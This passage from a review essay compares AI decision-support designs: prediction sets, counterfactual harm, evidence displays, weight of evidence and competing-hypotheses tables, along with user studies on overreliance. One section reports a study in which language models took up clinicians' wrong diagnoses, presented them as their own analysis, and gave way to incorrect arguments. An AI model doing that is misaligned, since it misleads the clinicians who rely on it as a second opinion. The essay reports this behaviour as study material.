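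Over the whole experiment, accuracy was 41% without AI, 63% with the top answer, 64% with the top ten and 66% with prediction sets. The small advantage of prediction sets depends on the mix of photographs. Based on the figures for distorted photographs, accuracy with prediction sets is about 19 points higher than with the top answer on hard photographs and about 10 points lower on easy ones. At those rates, prediction sets give higher overall accuracy only if more than about a third of the photographs are hard. In the experiment, half were hard.

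The comparison has several weaknesses. The displays of one and ten answers showed the AI's probabilities but the prediction sets did not, so people may have rejected correct answers in the sets because they could not see how confident the AI was. Each combination of type, difficulty and set length had only ten photographs, and the statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between photographs, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The prediction sets also included the correct answer for 90% of the hard distorted photographs, although the guarantee no longer applied to them. The sets would presumably have helped less if they had included it less often.

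Even a long list can keep people from looking elsewhere. On the distorted photographs, 48% of participants with prediction sets never gave an answer from outside the set, whereas only 3% of those with a single answer accepted it every time. Some of this difference is reasonable, because the sets contained the correct answer far more often than the single answer was right. But the difference also fits Harada and colleagues' trial, in which physicians took many of their diagnoses from a list even when the correct one was missing.

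### Requiring an answer from the set

In both trials, people could ignore the AI. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested a stricter design in which people must choose an answer from the set. Straitouri and colleagues later built a wildfire game with the same requirement. Under this design, people don't have to judge when to overrule the AI, and their accuracy depends on two quantities.

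accuracy = share of sets that contain the truth × how often people then pick it

People are exactly as accurate as the AI if every set has just one answer, because they always pick it, and as accurate as they would be alone if every set contains all the answers. Sets of intermediate size can make people more accurate than either the AI or people alone. In Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's experiment, the AI was right 84.8% of the time and people alone 76.0%. If moderately short sets contained the right answer 93% of the time, and people then picked it 95% of the time, they would be right 88% of the time overall.

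The 2,751 online participants sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories. In the strict version they had to choose from the prediction set, while the lenient version let them pick any category through an "Other" option. People were more accurate with the strict version at every coverage level worth using. According to Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, people using the lenient version seldom chose the correct category when the set lacked it, and more often chose a wrong one when the set contained it. Some of those wrong choices were inside the set, where the strict version would not have prevented them, so this only partly explains why the strict version did better.

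The best coverage level depends on how well people choose from sets of different lengths, so designers have to find it by experiment. With 120 past cases there are only 120 possible cut-offs, and Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found a way to learn about all of them from roughly seven answers. They assume that a person who picks the correct option from one set would also have picked it from any smaller set that contained it, so they can infer from one answer what would have happened with many other cut-offs.

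This assumption is plausible for photographs, and people in the experiment did tend to be more accurate with smaller sets. It is less safe to assume for treatments. Removing a decoy, like the inferior drug in Schwartz and Chapman's experiment, can make people less likely to choose the drug it made look better, even if that drug is the right one.

### Harm from excluded answers

The strict design can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the woman with the swollen calf actually has heart failure, to which the AI gave 5%, and her doctor recognises it. If the set contains only pneumonia and a clot, the doctor has to choose a wrong diagnosis. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, use the term counterfactual harm for cases where a person would have been right alone but is wrong with the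 system.

If smaller sets never make people worse at picking a truth they contain, harm occurs only when the person would have been right and the set leaves the truth out. Designers can then estimate it from answers that people gave on their own, without exposing anyone to the system. They count the past cases in which the person was right but the set would have excluded the truth, and accept a cut-off only if

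(harmed cases + 1) / (past cases + 1) ≤ chosen limit

If the limit on harm is 1%, the method allows harm in at most nine of 999 past cases, or in none if there are only 99. Under a weaker assumption, which researchers can test, the method gives only a lower and an upper bound on harm, and the gap between them is often large.

Straitouri and colleagues tested five classifiers on photographs and found that every cut-off that excluded any answers caused some harm. The most accurate settings harmed more than 1% of cases. They estimated accuracy partly with a model of how people choose, but the answers of the 2,751 participants showed the same trade-off. A hospital might accept this harm if the system corrected many more errors than it caused, but a doctor who had recognised the disease and could not record it would find it harder to accept.

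*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes a design that addresses the harm directly. The person first proposes a set of answers, and the AI then revises it. With high probability, the AI must keep the correct answer if the person's set contains it and add it if the set does not. Within those limits, the final set should be as small as possible. A doctor who had correctly listed heart failure would then usually still see it in the final set.

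This gets harder when the person and the AI exchange several proposals, because the AI's sets can anchor what the person proposes next. Designers then can't use past cases to predict how people will behave, so they can't set the cut-offs in advance.

Evidence from clinicians is more indirect. Straitouri and colleagues cite a study by Jain and colleagues of a Google tool that shows several possible skin conditions. Physicians and nurses who used it improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. The study compared them with unaided clinicians, so it does not show whether several answers worked better than one would have.

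### Coverage and the decision

Jessica Hullman, who also worked on the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, questions whether coverage is the right target. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), she and her colleagues compare prediction sets with calibrated probabilities, which match how often each answer turns out to be true. Someone who knows these probabilities and how good or bad each outcome would be can work out which action is best on average. A prediction set does not determine a best action, because people can reasonably use the same set in different ways.

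With a cut-off of 0.85, for example, a patient with an 80% chance of pneumonia and a 16% chance of a clot gets the same set as one with a 45% chance of each, though a doctor might reasonably treat the two patients differently. If the chance of a clot is 14%, the set leaves it out, even though that chance is still high enough to justify a scan. A missed clot and a missed cold lower coverage equally, but a doctor would want the dangerous disease on the list even when it is unlikely.

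Hullman and colleagues also ask how designers should allow for experts who know things the AI does not. The designers set the cut-off using the AI's probabilities alone. If the AI's data do not include the woman's swollen calf, coverage may be much lower than 90% for patients with swollen calves, and the doctor cannot tell this from the set.

A prediction set can also contain the correct class and still be a poor guide. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for images of cervical cells with the labels that several experts had given each image. Three versions of conformal prediction reliably included the true class, but they often added classes that the experts considered unlikely, each of which is another disease for a doctor to rule out.

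One reply is that prediction sets suit people who care more about avoiding bad outcomes than about doing well on average. Kiyani and colleagues defend this view, and Hullman and colleagues discuss it. Suppose a doctor compares the worst outcome of each treatment across the diseases in the set, and picks the treatment whose worst outcome is least bad. If the sets have 90% coverage, the actual outcome will be at least that good in at least 90% of cases. For the woman with pneumonia and a clot in her set, this rule excludes antibiotics alone, because they would leave a clot untreated. But the rule offers no protection in the other 10% of cases, which may include the most dangerous ones.

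Another reply is that accurate probabilities are hard to get. Neural networks are often overconfident, and the best choice according to wrong probabilities can be a bad one. Conformal prediction reaches its average coverage even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. But this is a reason to correct the probabilities as well as show sets, and a display could include both. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing sets against lists with corrected probabilities, which would show whether people reject correct answers because of the extra options or because they cannot see how likely each one is.

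## How evidence for and against each hypothesis is presented

A prediction set can show that pneumonia and a clot in the lung are both plausible, but not why. An evidence display shows the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leaves the conclusion to the doctor. The computer scientist Tim Miller calls this approach evaluative AI.

### Miller's argument

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two imaginary friends with excellent judgment. Bluster always says what you should do and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you have in mind, then gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller described them in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. Most decision aids work like Bluster, and Miller gives three reasons why they should work like Prudence.

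One objection to recommendations is that they take control away from the person who has to decide. A doctor who is shown a diagnosis of pneumonia and the reasons for it can accept or reject it, but learns little about how well a blood clot would explain the symptoms. Even an explanation that compares the two usually gives only reasons for the AI's choice and against the alternative, as GPT-4's comments did in the melanoma case from the radiology trial.

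However, letting people choose the questions helps only if they ask the right ones, and a doctor who never thinks of a clot will not ask about it. Miller suggests that the tool can first narrow down the options. One sketch shows a skin cancer tool that highlights three of seven diagnoses and lets the doctor look up the evidence on each. This is still a list of candidates, with evidence attached, so it can omit the true diagnosis. Giving the doctor control can also reduce accuracy if the AI is better than the doctor. Miller accepts that recommendations may work best for decisions made at scale, and intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with higher stakes.

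Miller's second reason is that people rarely engage with explanations of an answer they have already seen. In several experiments, explanations did not reduce overreliance, and in some they increased it. Miller sees "a very real risk" that people who ignore explanations could ignore evidence too, but expects people to pay more attention when they choose which hypothesis to examine and the tool follows their way of reasoning.

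It is also unclear how far the second reason applies to experts. Miller notes that the studies that found little engagement mostly tested members of the public on low-stakes decisions. The radiologists benefited from step-by-step reasoning, which suggests that doctors do use explanations.

Miller argues that good decision-makers compare hypotheses, drawing on the psychologist Gary Klein's studies of experts, who use intuition to find a few likely options and then look for evidence for and against each one. But some of the research Miller cites favours testing one idea over weighing many. In a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists by Jenny Rudolph, those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. Trainees who quickly reached a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. In another 2003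 study, of diagnosis in gastroenterology, intuition clearly outperformed systematic hypothesis testing.

These findings support showing doctors the evidence against their favoured diagnosis more than they support giving every diagnosis equal space. The results may also partly reflect good first guesses, which a display of evidence does not provide.

Miller expects evaluative AI to take more mental effort than recommendations and to be less well liked, even though people chose Prudence in a show of hands. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) also accepts that it takes more effort, but argues that the effort can be worthwhile in fields such as medicine and law, when the decision-maker has time to explore the options.

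### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence analysts made evidence displays by hand long before Miller's proposal. Richards Heuer of the US Central Intelligence Agency devised the best-known method. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes it as an eight-step procedure that also leaves a record of what the analyst considered.

The analyst draws a table with hypotheses in columns and evidence in rows. Working row by row, the analyst rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst then removes evidence that does not distinguish between the hypotheses and adds up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first. Finally, the analyst checks how far the conclusion depends on a few key items and lists future observations that could change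 it.

A doctor might fill in the table like this for the woman with the swollen calf.

| Finding | Pneumonia | Clot in the lung | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight fever | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Cough | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sharp pain on one side | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Recent flight | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Swollen left calf | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum of negative ratings | −1 | 0 | −2 |

Filling in the row for the calf makes it hard to overlook that pneumonia does not explain the swelling. But the clot ranks first only because of the −1 in that row. Pneumonia does not rule out a swollen calf, so another doctor might enter 0 and get a tie.

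Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, criticise the method for not defining consistency and for ignoring positive ratings. Because only negative ratings count, a hypothesis with four ratings of 2 and one of −2 loses to a hypothesis with three ratings of 0, one of 1 and one of −1, although most of the evidence strongly supports the first. This favours vague hypotheses, because little evidence can count against them.

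Mandel and colleagues tested the method in a randomised trial with 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had just learned it and had to use it. The analysts judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, the man has a 46% chance of being a Conda, 31% of being a Dengo, 15% of being a Bango and 8% of being an Acanda. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the notes the same analysts wrote during the task.

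| Result | With the method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The method did not improve accuracy. Analysts who used it had five points more error than those who did not, but this difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2 to 11 points). Neither group did well, since random numbers would have given an average error of 33 points.

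Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the negative ratings, so the trial tested the method as people use it rather than as Heuer designed it. Following it more closely might not have helped, because the method has no step for population shares. The published figures imply that the 12 characteristics alone make the man slightly more likely to be an Acanda (36%) than a Conda (33%), so an analyst who weighed all the evidence perfectly but left out population shares would have chosen the wrong tribe. The task was therefore an unusually hard test of the method, which might do better when the hypotheses are about equally common.

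In a later experiment, described in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020), 227 Canadian graduates used reports of varying reliability to judge whether graffiti was by a gang member or a street artist. Those who used the method were no more consistent than those who did not. Users of the method also tended to treat evidence that favoured neither hypothesis as if it favoured one. Karvetski and Mandel describe another experiment in which users of the method treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent.

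The method helped analysts in the tribe trial recognise which evidence was useful. But among those who used it, the analysts who were better at recognising useful evidence were not noticeably more accurate. Recognising useful evidence is not enough if people then combine it badly, and an AI can combine it for them.

### Weight of evidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built an evidence display, which they tested on house prices, using a measure called weight of evidence. For a finding x and a hypothesis h, it is

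woe = log[P(x given h) / P(x given not-h)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative one counts against it, and 0 does neither. With base-2 logarithms, each added point doubles the odds of the hypothesis.

Suppose a patient has a fever but no cough. Fever is four times as likely in patients with influenza as in other patients, so its weight is log₂(4) = +2. The absence of a cough is a quarter as likely in patients with influenza as in other patients, so its weight is log₂(1/4) = −2. The two weights cancel out, so if 20% of the clinic's patients have influenza, this patient's probability of having it is also 20%.

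An AI that showed only its verdict would give this patient a 20% probability of influenza, the same as a patient it knew nothing about. The evidence display shows two strong findings that conflict, which gives the doctor something to investigate. If the patient has taken cough medicine, the absence of a cough is weak evidence against influenza, and disregarding it raises the probability to 50%.

Le and colleagues allow such corrections by multiplying each weight by an importance that the user can set. For example, a clinician could give zero importance to dense hair in a photograph of a skin lesion. The same setting would also let a doctor convinced of pneumonia dismiss the swollen calf.

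The weights also depend on the alternatives, because "not-h" covers every other disease the model considers. Suppose fever occurs in 80% of patients with influenza, 80% of those with pneumonia and 10% of those with colds. If six out of seven patients without influenza have colds and the rest have pneumonia, fever occurs in 20% of them, which gives the ratio of four. On a ward where half of the patients without influenza have colds and half have pneumonia, fever occurs in 45% of them. For the same patient, the ratio is then 1.8 and the weight only about +0.8.

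### Recovering the AI's answer

An evidence display withholds the AI's verdict only in part, because anyone can work it out from the weights:

log(final odds) = log(prior odds) + sum of the weights

The prior odds are the odds before considering the findings. Suppose the woman in the emergency department has either pneumonia or a clot, and pneumonia is four times as common.

| Item | Weight for pneumonia over a clot |
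|---|---|
| Prior odds of 4 to 1 | +2 |
| Fever | +1 |
| Cough | +1 |
| Recent flight | −2 |
| Swollen left calf | −3 |
| Total | −1 |

A total of −1 means odds of 1 to 2, so the model estimates a 33% chance of pneumonia and a 67% chance of a clot. If the display listed every row but hid the total, the doctor could still find it by adding the rows. Le and colleagues hid the AI's prediction but showed participants the weights for all three price ranges. Because the three ranges were equally common in their data, their formula implies that the model predicts the range with the largest total.

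A person who relies on the weights can therefore still repeat the AI's error. If the model gives far too little weight to a swollen calf, the doctor may too. But the doctor can also see which findings count against the answer and correct a row that looks wrong, which isn't possible when the AI gives only its conclusion.

Leaving out the prior odds can mislead people too. Without the first row, the total is −3, and pneumonia seems to have an 11% chance instead of 33%. Leaving out the population shares in the tribe task is the same mistake.

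The sum is exact only if the findings are independent within each hypothesis, as Le and colleagues' model assumes. Fever and chills usually occur together, so if each has a weight of +2, adding them counts much of the evidence twice. In the influenza example, adding both would raise the probability from 20% to 80%, but the true figure might be little more than the 50% from fever alone. With three or more diseases, the sum is usually only approximate even with this independence.

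*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a working version for skin cancer. The user uploads a photograph and picks one of seven diagnoses, and the tool shows how strongly each visual feature counts for or against it. In a test on 140 images, the model was about as accurate as the ordinary image classifier it is built on, even with only eight features. In one version the features have names, such as "irregular streaks", but in the other they only have numbers, so a doctor has to work out from example images what "Feature 3" is before judging whether it matters. The researchers had not yet tested the tool with doctors.

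### Displays built from arguments

Weight of evidence links each finding directly to a hypothesis, but medical reasoning often has intermediate steps. For example, a positive virus test supports a diagnosis of viral pneumonia, which in turn supports antiviral treatment. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes representing such chains with formal argumentation, a branch of AI that models how claims support and attack one another.

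The proposal treats every finding, diagnosis and treatment as a claim with a starting weight between 0 and 1. Weighted links show which claims support or attack others. A formula calculates each claim's final strength from its starting weight and the strengths of the claims that support or attack it. In the paper's simplified example, symptoms such as fever and cough are linked to diagnoses such as viral pneumonia and asthma, which are linked to three treatments. When every claim starts at 0.5 and every link has a weight of 1, antivirals and antibiotics both score 0.40 and a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, scores 0.31.

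A doctor who disagrees can change a weight or add a missing claim, which updates the ranking. Yin and colleagues also list principles that a good ranking should satisfy. For example, new support for a hypothesis should never lower its rank, and equal support and opposition should cancel out. Several existing formulas satisfy both, but the researchers do not know whether any of them prevents small changes in the weights from causing large changes in the ranking. In their example, a small change to one weight could break the tie between antivirals and antibiotics.

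The scores are also harder to interpret than weights of evidence. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which applies a similar method to descriptions of data, points out that the scores are not calibrated probabilities and that someone has to choose the starting values. A score of 0.40 for antivirals does not mean there is a 40% chance that they are the right treatment. A weight of evidence can at least be estimated from how often a finding occurs with each disease.

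The proposal also brings back a ranked list, which Yin and colleagues describe as the system's preferences and not a final decision. Doctors may still treat the top entry as the AI's answer, as most of the radiologists did. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test the display on users.

### When the person names the hypothesis

Like Prudence, an evaluative AI may wait for the person to propose a hypothesis. If it uses fixed weights of evidence, a question about pneumonia does not change them, and the swollen calf counts against pneumonia however strongly the doctor believes in it. When a language model writes the evidence, as in one conversational design that Yin and colleagues mention, the doctor's hypothesis is part of the model's input, so there is a greater risk that it will affect what the model writes.

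*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how clinicians' input influences AI recommendations, using 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight language models. Each model first listed possible diagnoses from the case alone. It then received the case again with a clinician's diagnoses and planned next steps, and was told to do its own analysis.

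When the clinician's list omitted the true diagnosis, the share of AI lists that included it fell by 5.4 percentage points on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. When the clinician's list contained the true diagnosis, the share rose by 20.4 points, partly because the models could copy it.

Lopez and colleagues use the term "content steering" for when a model adopts the clinician's ideas and presents them as its own analysis. A doctor who suspects pneumonia may then mistake the model's repetition of that suspicion for a second opinion. The models also repeated, at least once in 20 runs, an average of 32.1% of the next steps that experts had rated as potentially fatal. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut this to 5.3%.

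The researchers also had simulated clinicians argue with the models. Some argued for the correct diagnosis when the model was wrong, and others argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis when the model was right.

| Model | Gave way when the clinician was right | Gave way when the clinician was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% | 1.03 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
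| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% | about 4 |

The ratio in the last column works like the one in the weight-of-evidence formula. It shows how much the odds that the clinician is right should rise when the model changes its answer to agree with the clinician. The odds barely change when GPT-4o does this, but they rise about fourfold when GPT-5 with reasoning does, as they did for influenza when the patient had a fever. However, GPT-5 with reasoning also rejected nearly three-quarters of the correct arguments, so its agreement is more informative partly because it is harder to correct.

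These experiments apply only indirectly to evidence displays, because the models produced lists of diagnoses and next steps. Asking the models for evidence on both sides might steer them less. The effects were also strongest in older models.

When the clinician expressed doubt, with a sentence such as "I am not confident in my reasoning", the three models tested recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to misleading input and still benefited from expert input. Lopez and colleagues also suggest getting the AI's own list before telling it what the clinician thinks, especially with models that readily change their answers to match the clinician's.

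A doctor who sees the AI's list first may anchor on it, and an AI given the doctor's diagnosis first may repeat it. A system could avoid both problems by having the AI analyse the case alone and withholding the result until the doctor has named a hypothesis. Lopez and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

The doctor would then get evidence on pneumonia that their suspicion had not influenced, but might still never ask about a clot. Miller suggests the tool could intervene when its assessment differs strongly from the person's choice, and prompt them to consider the diagnoses it rates most likely. This would raise the possibility of a clot, but also reveal much of the AI's answer.

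## What happens when people get evidence but no recommendation

People who see evidence but no recommendation cannot anchor on the AI's answer, so this approach should help most when that answer is wrong. But the evidence can still lead them to the same wrong answer, and when the AI is right, they may miss the correct answer without its recommendation.

Before Miller proposed evaluative AI, Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, gave some people an AI's explanation without the recommendation it supported. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports that these people made better decisions and learned more. However, Le and colleagues note that the AI in that study was always right, so it could not show whether withholding the recommendation protects people when the AI is wrong.

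### Agreement with a hidden prediction

Le and colleagues tested their weight-of-evidence display on house prices, with 302 online participants from the United States, Britain and Australia. Each participant read six facts about each of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, such as its age and the quality of its construction. They then divided 100 points between a low, medium and high price according to how likely they thought each was. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was right about six and wrong about six.

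Some participants saw the AI's prediction and the weights of evidence for it. Others saw the same weights, but not the prediction or the price range the weights referred to. The rest could look up the weights for all three price ranges but did not see the prediction.

| Result | Prediction with its evidence | Evidence for an unnamed price range | Evidence on all three price ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
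| Overreliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.2% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Showing evidence on all three price ranges lowered overreliance by about 21 percentage points compared with showing the prediction (95% confidence interval roughly 15 to 27, calculated from the published standard deviations). It also raised underreliance by about 7 points (1 to 12). On average, participants shown the evidence agreed with 1.2 fewer of the six wrong predictions and 0.4 fewer of the six right ones. Whether this is better overall depends on how often the AI is right, and in this study it was right only half the time.

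The display also made people's agreement more selective. Participants who saw the prediction agreed with it 82% of the time when it was right and 74% when it was wrong, a difference of 8 points. With evidence for all three price ranges, the difference was 22 points. With evidence for an unnamed price range, it was only 5 points, because people could not tell what the evidence was about and often relied on their own impression of the house. Le and colleagues suggest that withholding the answer worked better in Gajos and Mamykina's study because the explanations there led more directly to the answer.

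Only one of the three groups in this experiment saw a prediction. For the other two, overreliance means agreement with a prediction they never saw. A participant who ignored the weights and judged each house by its age would still sometimes agree with the hidden prediction, and one who picked at random would agree a third of the time.

No group worked without AI, so we cannot tell how much of the 53.3% the evidence caused. The paper also defines overreliance inconsistently. In the text, it means giving the same wrong answer as the AI, but the printed formula includes any wrong answer on those houses.

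The Brier score measures how far people's stated probabilities were from what turned out to be true. Le and colleagues took the probability a participant gave to their answer, subtracted 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squared the result. Someone who gives a wrong answer a probability of 90% scores 0.81 on that house, while someone who gives it 60% scores 0.36.

A participant who always gave their preferred answer a 50% probability would score 0.25, however often they were right. All three groups averaged worse than 0.25, so people were too confident. The advantage of 0.023 for evidence on all three price ranges (95% confidence interval roughly 0.005 to 0.041) may therefore come partly from making people less confident, not just from better answers.

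Written comments support this explanation. In a second experiment, 95 new participants judged the same houses and explained each decision. On 10 of the 12 houses, those shown evidence for all three price ranges mentioned it more often than the other groups did. They also noticed when it was inconclusive. One wrote that "Both medium or low could be viable" about a house with similar evidence for a low and a medium price. Participants who saw only the evidence for the AI's prediction could not have made this comparison.

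### When the evidence is wrong

For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. The display made no recommendation, but every participant followed the evidence and chose medium. The correct answer was high. Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence.

The training may have contributed. In one practice example, all the evidence supported a medium price for a house, and participants were told that they could therefore be confident in that price, which was the correct answer. The instructions warned that the AI could be wrong about the evidence, but participants had little to check it against except their own impression of the house.

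The weights came from the same model that made the wrong prediction, so comparing them across price ranges was unlikely to expose the mistake. Evidence from outside the model gives people a better chance of catching its mistakes. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 online participants to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including one about whether a windmill ever generates as much energy as it took to build. All participants saw the verdict and how certain the AI was, and could open two documents the AI had used. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither.

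Participants chose to use the AI's verdict in 73.4% of cases when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference. In their comments, participants said they trusted the AI less when its verdict contradicted the documents. The house-price participants could not check the AI this way, because all their evidence came from it.

However, the two experiments are not directly comparable. In one, participants could either use the AI's verdict or "do more research", so they could express doubt without finding the right answer. Every group in that experiment could open the documents, so it also did not measure how much the documents helped.

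In an early version of the task, people had to say whether each claim was true or false. Some testers concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, so Warren and colleagues changed the question to draw attention back to the AI. People who have good evidence may have little need for the AI's answer.

Documents can also mislead people, since one full of numbers can seem trustworthy even when the numbers are wrong. The researchers had left out the names of the sources, and some participants looked for other signs of reliability, such as statistics.

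Le and colleagues later compared the two kinds of display with clinicians, using the skin cancer tool they had built. According to the instructions (*Overview*), each participant judged 16 images of skin lesions, eight with each display. One display gave the AI's diagnosis with the evidence for and against it, and the other gave only the evidence on the diagnoses participants selected. With both displays, participants divided 100 points among seven possible diagnoses.

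This task gives people more ways to catch deceptive evidence than the house-price task did. The tool marks each feature on the image and shows five other images with a similar feature, so a clinician can check whether the feature is there. The study's protocol, *Domain 2*, lists seven features, including hair, which Le and colleagues use as an example of evidence that a clinician should ignore.

But clinicians can avoid evidence that might change their minds. The tutorial, *Understanding the Web Interface of Hypothesis-Driven Decision-Aid*, told participants they did not need to look at every diagnosis. A clinician who suspected a harmless mole might therefore never see how well the evidence fitted melanoma.

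The study ended with a survey and an interview about the two displays. Unlike the house-price participants, each clinician used both and could compare them directly. Each clinician saw only eight images per display, which is too few to estimate their error rate well, so the design is better suited to learning how clinicians use the evidence.

### Evidence on request

Kornowicz tested a version closer to Miller's proposal, in which people decide whether to look at the evidence. In October 2024, 375 online participants in Germany each read 20 facts about four real people, such as their age and whether they worked part-time, then estimated how likely each person was to earn more than the median income. The AI, a simple statistical model, was right about 15 of the 20 people used in the experiment.

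The evidence came from SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction into contributions from each fact. In a pretest, people had trouble understanding the bar charts of these contributions, so Kornowicz added descriptions written by GPT-4o.

| Display | Participants | Brier score | Average time per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
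| Evidence, always visible | 64 | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
| Evidence on request | 91 | 0.230 | 52 seconds |

The recommendation was the AI's estimated probability. Always answering with that probability would have given a Brier score of 0.178, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

Kornowicz had predicted that participants who could request evidence would make the best estimates. They had the worst average score, although the five groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.154). Participants in all three groups with evidence took significantly longer than those with no AI or only a recommendation, but they did not report greater mental effort.

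The displays may have differed in how well they worked, even though the experiment found no significant difference. Participants made only four estimates each, so their scores varied widely. Evidence on request scored 0.057 worse than a recommendation alone, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.09 before adjusting for multiple comparisons. This is the largest of the ten pairwise differences, so it probably overstates the true one. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that people do best when they choose which evidence to see.

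Only 57 of the 91 participants who could request evidence (63%) always opened the evidence both for and against. This explains at most part of the group's poor average. If those who opened everything had done as well as people who were always shown the evidence, and the rest as well as people without AI, the group would have scored about 0.19. The gap between that and its actual score may be due to chance.

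In Warren and colleagues' experiment, a similar share, 64%, opened both documents for every claim. Among participants who got no written explanation, 83% did so, compared with 55–57% of those who got one. A summary seems to make people less likely to check the evidence behind it. Participants who trusted the AI more also reported using the documents less (r = −0.29), so the people most likely to follow a wrong answer may also check it less often.

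Kornowicz also asked participants to describe how they had made their estimates. Those without AI mentioned 3.1 of the 20 facts on average, compared with 1.6 for those who could request evidence and 2.0 for those who got only a recommendation. Kornowicz suggests that people with any kind of AI help left some of the thinking to the AI. But these participants could also write about the AI, so they may have considered just as many facts and mentioned fewer of them.

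The experiment provides little evidence about anchoring because Kornowicz did not report separate results for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

### How much evidence people need before saying yes

Displays can also change which mistakes people make without changing how many they make. Signal detection theory describes this with two measures. Sensitivity (d′) is how well a person can tell cases where the answer is yes from cases where it is no. The criterion (c) is how much evidence the person needs before saying yes. Both depend on the hit rate, the share of yes cases in which the person says yes, and the false alarm rate, the share of no cases in which the person says yes.

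d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 69% into about 0.5 and 93% into about 1.5. Percentages below 50% give negative values, so 31% becomes about −0.5 and 7% becomes about −1.5.

Suppose two doctors each see 100 patients with a clot in the lung and 100 without. One needs strong evidence before diagnosing a clot, and the other needs much less.

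| Doctor | Clots found | False alarms | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs strong evidence | 69 of 100 | 7 of 100 | 162 of 200 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Needs less evidence | 93 of 100 | 31 of 100 | 162 of 200 | 2.0 | −0.5 |

The two doctors are equally accurate and equally good at telling the two kinds of patient apart, but the stricter one misses 31 clots and the more lenient one misses seven. The more lenient doctor is probably safer if a false alarm leads only to an extra scan, but a stricter threshold is better when saying yes means accusing someone of a crime.

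The difference also matters when yes cases are rarer than they were in the experiment. If only one patient in ten has a clot, the stricter doctor is right 91% of the time and the other only 71%. A test with equal numbers of patients with and without clots would not reveal this gap in accuracy.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures to compare recommendations with evidence. They gave 290 British online participants 20 puzzles of 16 words each and asked whether a particular theme was present among the words. The puzzles contained misleading words that seemed to fit the theme. The AI's answers came from GPT-4, and the researchers set its accuracy at 70%. Participants learned whether their answer was correct after each of the first ten puzzles but not after the last ten.

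Brier scores did not differ significantly between the five groups, and neither did sensitivity. The criterion did.

| Display | Change in criterion compared with no AI (95% CI) |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 (−0.31 to −0.07) |
| Recommendation with explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 (−0.46 to −0.22) |
| Recommendation with tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 (−0.33 to −0.09) |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 (−0.21 to 0.03) |

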